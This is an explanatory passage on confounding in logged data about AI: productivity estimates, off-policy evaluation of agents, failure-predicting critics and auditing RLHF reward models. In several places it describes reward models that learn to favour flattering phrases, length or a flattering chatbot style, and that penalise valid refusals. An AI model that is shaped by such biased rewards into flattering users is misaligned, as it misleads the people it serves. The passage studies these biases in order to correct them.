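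People tend to use AI where they expect it to help, and usage logs leave out most of their other tasks, which pushes estimates of AI's benefit upward. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff members. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The results implied that AI sped up the work by a factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR considers these figures a soft upper limit on the true productivity gain.

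One reason is that people do not spend all day on such tasks. Someone who works four hours at four times the usual speed and spends four hours in meetings does the equivalent of 20 hours' work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times. Another is that people use AI to do things they would have skipped if the work had been harder. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call work "Cadillac tasks" when the apparent speedup greatly exceeds the gain in value. Epoch AI similarly warns, about its estimate from code records, that engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

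Errors grow when analysts extrapolate time savings on delegated tasks to a whole economy. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) examines a calculation in which Claude reduces task time by 80% across about 11% of work, weighted by wages. This implies an output gain of around 17% (0.11 × ln 5). METR thinks that is probably too high and distinguishes individual tasks from the groups they belong to. For example, if people used Claude for only half the work in each group, the same formula would give about 9%.

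### Logs written by AI agents

A log can be free of hidden confounding if AI agents chose all the actions in it. An agent based on a language model chooses each action from the text in front of it, which includes its instructions, its earlier actions and the responses to those actions. If the log contains all of that text, it contains everything that influenced the action except the random draw that selects the words. Developers can also record the probability of each action, so analysts don't have to estimate propensities.

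*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) covers the evaluation of agents from logged data, with tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. If the probabilities of the logged actions are known, the importance weights are correct, but they can still become very large over a long run, as they do for long courses of treatment. If the agent always picks its most likely action, the log has no examples of the alternatives.

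The researchers avoid these weights by training a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action. The new agent chooses an action based on each predicted response, and the world model predicts the next response, until the task ends. The average reward over many simulations estimates the agent's value. In their tests, this method ranked agents more accurately than standard off-policy evaluation (OPE).

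The method could introduce its own bias because the world model favours responses that would lead the new agent to act as the logged agents did. The real next web page depends on what an agent clicks, not on which agent clicks it. With the full ratio $\pi_e/\pi_b$, this preference would average out, but Liu and colleagues leave out $\pi_b$ because they treat it as unknown. They argue that this keeps simulations close to situations in the log. An auditor could rerun the evaluation without the preference to see how much the estimate changes.

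They treat $\pi_b$ as unknown because a log may mix several models, prompts and versions. Such mixing doesn't necessarily cause confounding. If a coin toss chose the configuration for each run, the actions would still be unrelated to any hidden difficulty. But if staff gave the hardest tickets to a cautious configuration, and nothing in the text revealed the difficulty, caution would seem to cause failure. The same problem arises when people edit an agent's plan halfway through a run and the log attributes the edited actions to the agent. An auditor therefore needs to know who or what chose both the configuration and the actions.

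### Predicting failure and preventing it

Some companies use a second model, called a critic, to predict whether an agent's run will fail, and intervene based on its predictions. Developers can measure the critic's accuracy on logs of uninterrupted runs, but those logs don't show what would have happened after an intervention. For example, a critic might perfectly identify impossible tasks, but intervening wouldn't make those runs succeed.

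*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' success rates on the same tasks with and without a critic that predicts failure. Given one failing and one successful run, the critic would rate the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The paper tests each response with and without an adjustment to the critic's probabilities, which makes four versions. The table shows the success rate without the critic and the best rate among the four versions with it.

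| Test | Agent's model | Without critic | Best with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several documents) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA (varied tasks for an assistant) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
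| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

Choosing the best of four versions favours the critic, yet it did not improve success in any of the first six rows. An interruption can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also derail one that would have succeeded. Let $p$ be the failure rate without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it disrupts. The change in the success rate is

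$$\Delta = p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

so intervention helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$. If it rescues 20% of failures and disrupts 10% of successes, the failure rate must exceed one third. Better prediction helps only if it raises $r$ or lowers $d$. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failure would improve success by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

They recommend estimating these rates with a pilot of about 50 tasks. On ALFWorld with Qwen-3-8B, the pilot gave a failure rate of 89%, a rescue rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. These rates put the threshold at 82%, and the pilot correctly predicted a benefit in the full test of 202 tasks. The estimates were rough, however, because the disruption rate depends entirely on the tasks that succeed, and at a success rate of 11%, only five or six of 50 do in a run. The baseline success rate in the full test was also low, at 5.8%.

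An ordinary log can't supply these rates because it contains each task only once, with or without an intervention. When a critic's score triggers the intervention, the log at least contains the reason for it, which it wouldn't if a person had acted on an impression. But if the system always intervenes above a fixed score, the log has no high-risk runs without an intervention, so overlap fails.

### What to log and what to randomise

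*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping an agent's inputs, every step of its run and its final output. It also recommends keeping the grader's input, scoring rules and decision, because grading itself can introduce errors. To judge claims about choices between people and AI, a company also needs to record the reasons for those choices before anyone knows the outcome.

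| Choice | What to record | What to randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does the task | Prompt, supplied documents, model version, settings and the user's reason for choosing | The model for a share of requests, with its name hidden |
| Which tasks people delegate | Every eligible task, including those people keep, with a difficulty estimate made at opening | Who handles each task on a list that staff can't change after the draw |
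| When a person steps in | Time, state of the run, the critic's score and the person's reason | Whether anyone steps in, for a share of flagged runs where failure would do little harm |

METR is considering a fixed task list, which would make it harder for developers to withhold the tasks that AI helps with most, and shorter experiments that might pay more. It is also considering assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. That would reduce selection among tasks, but more developers might refuse to take part, and the estimates would be less precise. If nobody will give up an established tool, a company can still randomise access to a new version, but this measures only the improvement over the old version.

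Such experiments don't have to be huge. Suppose a company randomly assigns 500 tasks to a takeover and 500 to the agent alone, and the true success rates are 77.5% and 70%. The 95% interval for the difference would be about 5.4 points either way, and the experiment would detect the benefit about three times in four. Staff should be free to override the random assignment when a failure could cause harm. The analyst should still compare tasks by their original assignment, because staff will most often override the assignments of tasks that look worst.

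Software that routes requests between models can randomise its choices continuously. It might send difficult-looking requests to the stronger model 90% of the time and easy-looking ones 10% of the time, recording the probability with each choice. To estimate how the stronger model would perform on all requests, the company could then give each easy-looking request that went to it a known weight of 1/0.1 = 10.

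## Auditing reward models trained on logged human behaviour

Companies also use logs of human choices to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use human judgements or behaviour to train a reward model, which scores an AI system's outputs. They then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. If the reward model treats a choice as a preference when people made it for another reason, that error becomes part of the system's training objective.

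### Three ways to fit a reward model

The most common data are pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the choice depends on the difference between the two rewards. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

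A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the logged choices as probable as possible. The formula is from 1952, and developers still use it. For example, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses it to train reward models on preference data from many sources.

The formula uses only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt would leave the fit unchanged, so the comparisons contain no direct information about whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to a different prompt.

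Clicks, copies and votes are cheaper to collect. Reward models trained on them usually predict the probability that a user will react positively to a response. The simplest models treat every response without a reaction as disliked.

Inverse reinforcement learning works from behaviour alone. It assumes that people mostly choose actions that serve their aims, and looks for the rewards that would make the logged actions sensible. For a single decision, a common version assumes

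$$\pi_b(a \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{r(x,a')}}$$

If people choose one action four times as often as another in the same situation, its reward is higher by ln 4, or 1.39.

| Data | Action | Outcome | Indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | Showing someone two particular responses | Which one the person prefers | Whatever led to that pair, such as dissatisfaction with a first response |
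| Clicks, copies and votes | Showing a response, then the user's decision to react | Whether the user liked it | For the reaction, strong feelings or a need to reuse the text |
| Observed behaviour | What the person did | What the person wanted to achieve, which the log often lacks | What the person saw or knew |

### Expert and lay users

Suppose experts write most of the technical prompts a chatbot receives and lay users write most of the everyday ones. Experts prefer a precise answer to a plain one in 80% of comparisons, and lay users do in 20%, whatever the prompt. The kind of user influences both the prompt and the preference, so it looks like a confounder.

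Whether a user's expertise is a confounder depends on the comparison. If a random draw decides which responses each person sees, the draw doesn't depend on that person's expertise, so comparing two responses to the same prompt is unconfounded for the people who write such prompts. Suppose experts write 90% of the technical prompts and choose the precise answer 80% of the time, while other users choose it 20% of the time. People then choose the precise answer in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of comparisons on those prompts, which is the correct figure for the current users.

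A figure estimated from the log may be wrong for other users. Suppose the company launches the chatbot in a new setting, where lay users write half of the technical prompts and the correct figure is 50%. The size of the error depends on how strongly prompt type was correlated with user type in the log.

| Share of technical prompts from experts | Precise answer preferred in the log | Error in the new setting | Lay users per 1,000 technical prompts |
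|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 points | 500 |
| 70% | 62% | 12 points | 300 |
| 90% | 74% | 24 points | 100 |
| 100% | 80% | 30 points | 0 |

In the first three rows, a developer who knew each user's expertise could fit separate preferences and reweight them for the new setting. Overlap fails in the last row because the log has no lay users with technical prompts.

Comparisons across prompts, however, are confounded because prompts are not randomly assigned to users. If experts write 90% of technical prompts and 10% of everyday ones, users prefer the precise answer 74% of the time on technical prompts and 26% on everyday ones. In this example, the difference comes entirely from who writes each kind of prompt, and the wording has no effect on anyone. A developer who sees only the percentages might wrongly conclude that technical wording makes people want precision.

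The Bradley–Terry formula can also fail when it is applied to the average preferences of users who differ. The formula implies that odds multiply, so if people prefer A to B at even odds and B to C at 9 to 1, they should prefer A to C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Suppose half the users prefer A to B 90% of the time and the other half 10%, while both halves prefer B to C 90% of the time. The pooled odds are still even for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C. But if the formula holds within each half, the first half prefers A to C 99% of the time and the second half 50%, so the average is 74% rather than 90%.

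*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that stays accurate in large samples when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails. It needs either a correct model of preferences or the correct probabilities with which the AI system produced the logged responses. A company can record those probabilities when it generates the responses. The method does not adjust for differences between the preferences of today's users and those of a different group.

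### Pairs that depend on dissatisfaction

Many products collect comparisons without randomising them. For example, a product might log a pair whenever a user asks for a second attempt and then says which response was better. Suppose the same model writes both attempts, half of its responses are good, and users ask for a second attempt only when the first is poor. Half the time the second attempt is good and wins. Otherwise both are poor, and the user picks one at random. Second attempts therefore win 75% of the comparisons, which gives them a reward advantage of ln 3, or about 1.10, even though the same model wrote both.

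This is confounding by indication in its original form, because a poor response prompts the second attempt. If a company switches to another model for second attempts, a reward model trained on these pairs will learn to favour that model's style. Random pairs avoid the problem, as random assignment does in experiments on model choice.

However, randomising whole responses does not randomise their separate features. If the accurate responses in a log are usually the long ones, a reward model can fit people's choices using length as well as accuracy, and may then give high scores to long, inaccurate responses. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate the features that should affect the reward from those that should not. In its tests, the resulting model was less sensitive than others to length and flattering phrases, and more sensitive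 to changes in the final answer to a mathematics problem. The method, called CausalRM, assumes that these features can be separated. An unrelated method for learning from user reactions has the same name.

### Recording what the user wanted

Asking users general questions about their aims may not give a developer the information needed to adjust for those aims. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) studied how much weight people gave to length when they rewarded AI responses. People who had asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave length less weight (p < 0.001). Once the analysis included these requests, the seven priorities that participants had stated in a survey added no detectable information (p = 0.171).

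That is a single attribute, and a p-value of 0.171 does not show that the survey was useless. Requests about length were also uncommon. The researchers detected requests for shorter responses from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, so they detected neither from at least 69%.

Another option is to ask for a reason with each comparison. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train reward models on choices between sequences of actions, each with a short explanation such as "avoids collisions". The model learns to give more weight to features connected to the stated reason than to other features. When the researchers changed which features occurred together, reward accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of other methods. The equivalent in an audit of treatment records would be a note in which the doctor explains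 each prescription, though it would help only if it gave the real reason.

### Clicks, copies and votes

Researchers studied biased user reactions to search results long before chatbots. People click on results near the top partly because of the results' position. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) corrected for this with propensity weights, and described randomising what people see as another principled solution.

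Chatbot reactions pose a further problem because users choose whether to react at all. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used data from Meta AI, a chatbot whose users can press and hold a response to give it a "Love" reaction. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, 10% of which had a Love reaction. The model sometimes penalised valid refusals because users rarely give refusals a Love reaction. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only marginally. The final system also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

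Someone who asks for dangerous instructions may prefer to receive them, so their reaction can accurately measure their own preference. It is a mistake to treat that reaction as the preference of everyone the answer would affect, and randomly assigning responses would not have corrected that mistake.

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses two other problems with logged reactions. Some reactions are noise, as when a user presses the wrong button. Users also react mostly to responses they feel strongly about, so the logged reactions do not represent all responses. The method corrects the training loss for errors and then weights each reaction by the inverse of its propensity, here the probability that a user gives feedback on that response.

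An earlier method for recommender systems, from a team with some of the same members, shows how such a correction works. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, write $\rho_{01}$ for the probability that someone who likes an item rates it negatively, and $\rho_{10}$ for the probability that someone who dislikes it rates it positively. Let $\ell_1$ be the model's loss if the true preference is positive and $\ell_0$ its loss if it is negative. The corrected losses for a positive and a negative rating are

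$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-\rho_{10})\,\ell_1-\rho_{01}\,\ell_0}{1-\rho_{01}-\rho_{10}},\qquad \tilde\ell_0=\frac{(1-\rho_{01})\,\ell_0-\rho_{10}\,\ell_1}{1-\rho_{01}-\rho_{10}}$$

Averaged over the errors, these equal the losses that the true preferences would give. Training then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{o_i}{\hat p_i}\,\tilde\ell_{(i)}$$

where $o_i$ is 1 if the user rated item $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat p_i$ is the estimated propensity to rate it, and $\tilde\ell_{(i)}$ is the corrected loss for the rating given.

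Suppose users like 60% of responses, wrongly downvote 20% of those they like and wrongly upvote 10% of those they dislike. If everyone votes, 0.8 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 52% of votes are positive. Subtracting the 10% wrong-upvote rate and dividing by 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7 gives the true 60%.

Li, Zheng and colleagues estimate the error rates by assuming that the data include at least one case certain to be positive and one certain to be negative. The highest predicted probability of a positive rating is then $1-\rho_{01}$, and the lowest is $\rho_{10}$. If even the best response pleases only 90% of users, its upvote rate is 73%. The method treats the real disagreement among users as misplaced clicks, so it takes $\rho_{01}$ to be 0.27 instead of 0.20, and the estimated approval rises from 60% to 67%.

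### What propensity weights leave out

Propensity weights remove bias when recorded features explain who reacts, as in the example where the patient log included severity. They fail when the decision to react also depends on unrecorded feelings. Suppose users like 80% of a chatbot's 500 factual answers and 40% of its 500 conversational ones, so the true approval rate is 60%.

Users vote on 10% of the answers they like and 30% of those they dislike, because annoyance makes people vote.

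| | Liked answers | Disliked answers | Upvotes | Downvotes | Propensity from recorded type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 400 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 0.14 |
| Conversational | 200 | 300 | 20 | 90 | 0.22 |

Raw approval is 60/180, or 33%. Weighting votes by the propensity to vote on each type of answer raises it only to 38%, because it gives upvotes and downvotes on the same type the same weight. The correct weights would be 10 for an upvote and 3.3 for a downvote, but calculating them requires knowing how people who didn't vote felt.

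A more detailed propensity model can help if the text of an answer predicts annoyance, but it cannot capture reasons specific to the user, such as a deadline or an earlier bad experience. Strong feelings are the kind of indication the log rarely records unless the user votes.

Wang, Pan and colleagues report that CausalRM produced gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of whether an AI system behaves safely. The mean absolute error of the rewards was 0.27 on the HelpSteer dataset, 0.225 on UltraFeedback and 0.119 on PKU-SafeRLHF. These results support the method under test conditions, but the three datasets contain deliberate ratings. Chatbot users react spontaneously, and their reasons for reacting may be harder to model.

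### When only positive reactions are visible

A copy button records approval but not disapproval. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a copy as the product of two hidden events, that the user liked the response and that the user is someone who acts in that situation. For example, people often copy a factual answer they like but rarely copy a pleasant conversation.

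ImplicitRM estimates both probabilities and uses them to divide the responses that users did not copy into three groups: liked but not acted on, disliked by someone ready to act, and disliked by someone who would not have acted anyway. The training objective is provably unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct.

That condition is hard to meet because the log shows only how often users copy a response, which is the product of how often they like it and how often they copy what they like. If users copy 20% of a certain kind of response, they may like 80% of them and copy 25% of those they like, or like 25% and copy 80% of those. Both explanations fit the log equally well, so choosing between them requires something outside the log, such as the form of the model or its earlier training.

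The researchers simulated missing reactions in datasets with known ratings, so they could check each model's predictions against them. The table shows R², the share of variation in the ratings that each model explained. The simple method treats every response without a reaction as disliked.

| Dataset | Simple method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.52 |
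| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.79 |

The advantage was largest when few satisfied users reacted. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when 10% of satisfied users reacted and 0.10 when 90% did. By default, the researchers built on a language model already trained as a reward model, which may have helped separate liking from the tendency to act. ImplicitRM also beat the simple method on PKU-SafeRLHF with five general language models.

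A company with a real log has no known ratings to check its reward model against, but it can collect some by asking a random sample of users whether they liked a response. A sample of 200 would estimate approval to within about 7 percentage points if everyone answered. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) uses such ratings to address hidden confounding in recommender systems, and describes earlier methods that use them to correct the propensity model. Users who don't answer may differ from those who do, which is the same problem the log has, so the company should report how many didn't answer.

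### When people know more than the log records

In inverse reinforcement learning, a missing indication can reverse the inferred goal. Return to the log of 1,000 patients, in which clinicians treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Treatment raises survival by 10 percentage points in severe cases and 5 in mild ones. Suppose treatment also has a burden, such as side effects, and the clinicians weigh the two:

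$$r(x,\text{treat})-r(x,\text{do not treat})=w\,\Delta(x)-c$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the gain in survival, $w$ is the value placed on survival and $c$ is the burden. Clinicians treat severe cases at odds of 4 to 1 and mild cases at odds of 1 to 4, so the left side is 1.39 for severe cases and −1.39 for mild ones. The equations $0.10w-c=1.39$ and $0.05w-c=-1.39$ give $w$ = 55.5 and $c$ = 4.16, so the clinicians think treatment is worth its burden when it raises survival by more than 7.5 percentage points.

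Without severity, the log shows that clinicians treat half of all patients, so the left side is zero, and treatment appears to lower survival by 15 percentage points. The equation becomes $0=-0.15w-c$. If the developer knows that the burden $c$ is 4.16, the estimate of $w$ is −27.7, which would mean that clinicians want fewer patients to survive. If the developer requires $w$ to be positive, $c$ must be negative, which would mean that clinicians enjoy giving burdensome treatment for its own sake.

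Imitating the clinicians would do less damage here than pursuing the inferred goal, which would mean aiming for deaths. A system that copied their overall treatment rate would treat a random half of patients, and 73.75% would survive, compared with 74.5% under the clinicians.

The error can occur even when no outcome is misleading. Suppose engineers decide whether an AI agent may release a software change without extra tests. They allow it for 95% of 900 ordinary changes and 5% of 100 changes to the payment system, but the log doesn't record which system a change affects. In the log, 860 of the 1,000 decisions allow release without extra tests, so the inferred reward favours skipping them by ln(860/140), or 1.82. For payment changes, the engineers actually favour running the tests by 2.94.

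### Research on confounded imitation

Imitation learning trains a system from an expert's demonstrations. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) divides imitation learning methods into behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, and inverse reinforcement learning. Both, according to the paper, rely on the learner's observations matching the expert's. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) studied the case where they differ. They derived a necessary and sufficient test, applied to a causal diagram of the task, for whether imitation is possible from the diagram and demonstrations. When a task fails the test, quantitative information in the demonstrations can sometimes still make imitation possible.

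How much harm hidden information does depends on what it affects. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that if it does not affect the reward, any policy consistent with the expert's data is optimal, given adequate overlap. If it affects the reward but not what happens next, the demonstrations may be useless for imitation, and copying them can produce a catastrophic policy. Hidden information that does affect what happens next is easier to handle, because later situations contain clues to it. The payment system in the example above would be the hard case if the log ended at the moment of release.

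*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) examines hidden information that stays fixed during a task. A learner that can practise the task, use its whole history and recover from early mistakes can eventually match the expert's average performance. Learners restricted to recorded demonstrations struggle, which is a disadvantage for anyone who has only a log. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the fixed case as a special case of a broader model, in which the expert's private information can change during the task and some hidden factors are invisible to the expert too.

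An auditor can use these distinctions when interviewing the people whose behaviour is in the log. The auditor should ask them to list what they could see or knew when they acted, and to say which items would have changed their choice. The inferred reward is suspect if the log omits any of those choice-changing items that also affect how good the result is.

### Audit steps for a reward model

The steps below differ in how much evidence supports them.

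| Step | Purpose | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the responses people compare, and their order | Prevent the reason for showing a response from affecting the comparison | Follows from random assignment, and has a long history in search |
| Ask a random sample of users for ratings | Learn how people who do not react feel | Recommender research uses such ratings |
| Ask for a reason with each comparison | Separate valued features from accidental ones | Tested by Hwang and colleagues |
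| Run negative controls | Detect order effects and differences between groups of users | Researchers have measured order effects; the control based on earlier votes is a proposal |
| Calculate a Λ range for reward differences | Find how much hidden confounding would reverse a ranking | Recommender research trains models with similar bounds; the use on reward differences is a proposal |
| Test the model on people who did not choose the prompt | Check whether preferences extend to other users | A proposal |

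Order is a convenient negative control, because a response does not get better by appearing second. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) asked paid workers to compare each response with the previous one, and 70% of their judgements favoured the current response. This corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.85 in the Bradley–Terry model. A response that people prefer 60% of the time on its merits has an advantage of only 0.41, so an order effect of this size could easily hide it. The effect averages out if the order is random, but if a company always shows its new model's response second, the effect will inflate the new model's reward scores.

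Users may still differ in hidden ways even if an auditor finds no order effect. To check for such differences, the auditor could compare how users who received different kinds of response had voted the day before. If one group had already been voting more favourably, and the company did not assign responses at random, the groups probably differed from the start. The earlier votes can serve as a test only if the auditor leaves them out of the adjustment, as with the fainting episodes in the patient log.

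An auditor choosing the Λ range for a reward model can draw on *PUID* (2026), which discusses an earlier method called Robust Deconfounder. This method assumes a limit on how far hidden factors can shift the probability that a user encounters an item, and trains a recommender to perform well anywhere within that limit. *PUID* argues that a single limit for all users is too low for those with sparse records and too high for those with detailed ones. The auditor could likewise set a higher Λ for new users than for users with a long history.

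Suppose a chatbot shows a flattering style and a blunt one 1,000 times each, at random. Each receives 200 votes, of which 80% are positive for the flattering style and 60% for the blunt one. A model fitted to the votes puts the flattering style ahead by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.98. Here the hidden confounding lies in the decision to vote, so Λ limits how much a user's unrecorded feelings can change the odds of voting. The bounds for yes-or-no outcomes give these ranges:

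| Λ | Reward advantage of the flattering style |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 1.2 | 0.56 to 1.42 |
| 2 | −0.58 to 2.57 |

The lower end reaches zero at a Λ of about 1.54. In the earlier example, where users voted on 10% of the answers they liked and 30% of those they disliked, the actual Λ was about 2, so the flattering style may not be better.

If liking or disliking an answer changes the odds of an upvote by the same factor for both styles, the reward difference stays at 0.98, however strong the effect. The ranking can reverse only if the effect differs between the styles, for example because pleased users tend to upvote a flattering chatbot while annoyed users mostly downvote a blunt one. The auditor can check for this by asking a random sample of non-voters what they thought of each style.

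To test a reward model on other users, the auditor could show lay users technical prompts written by experts and have them compare randomly chosen responses. In the first example, the model would predict that 74% prefer the precise answer, while the true figure for lay users is 20%. Fifty comparisons by different people would be enough to detect a gap that large. The test is weaker when the participants don't need the information, because they may judge mostly by style. Recruiting lay users who have a similar question of their own, such as patients trying to understand a scan report, would make the judgements more relevant.
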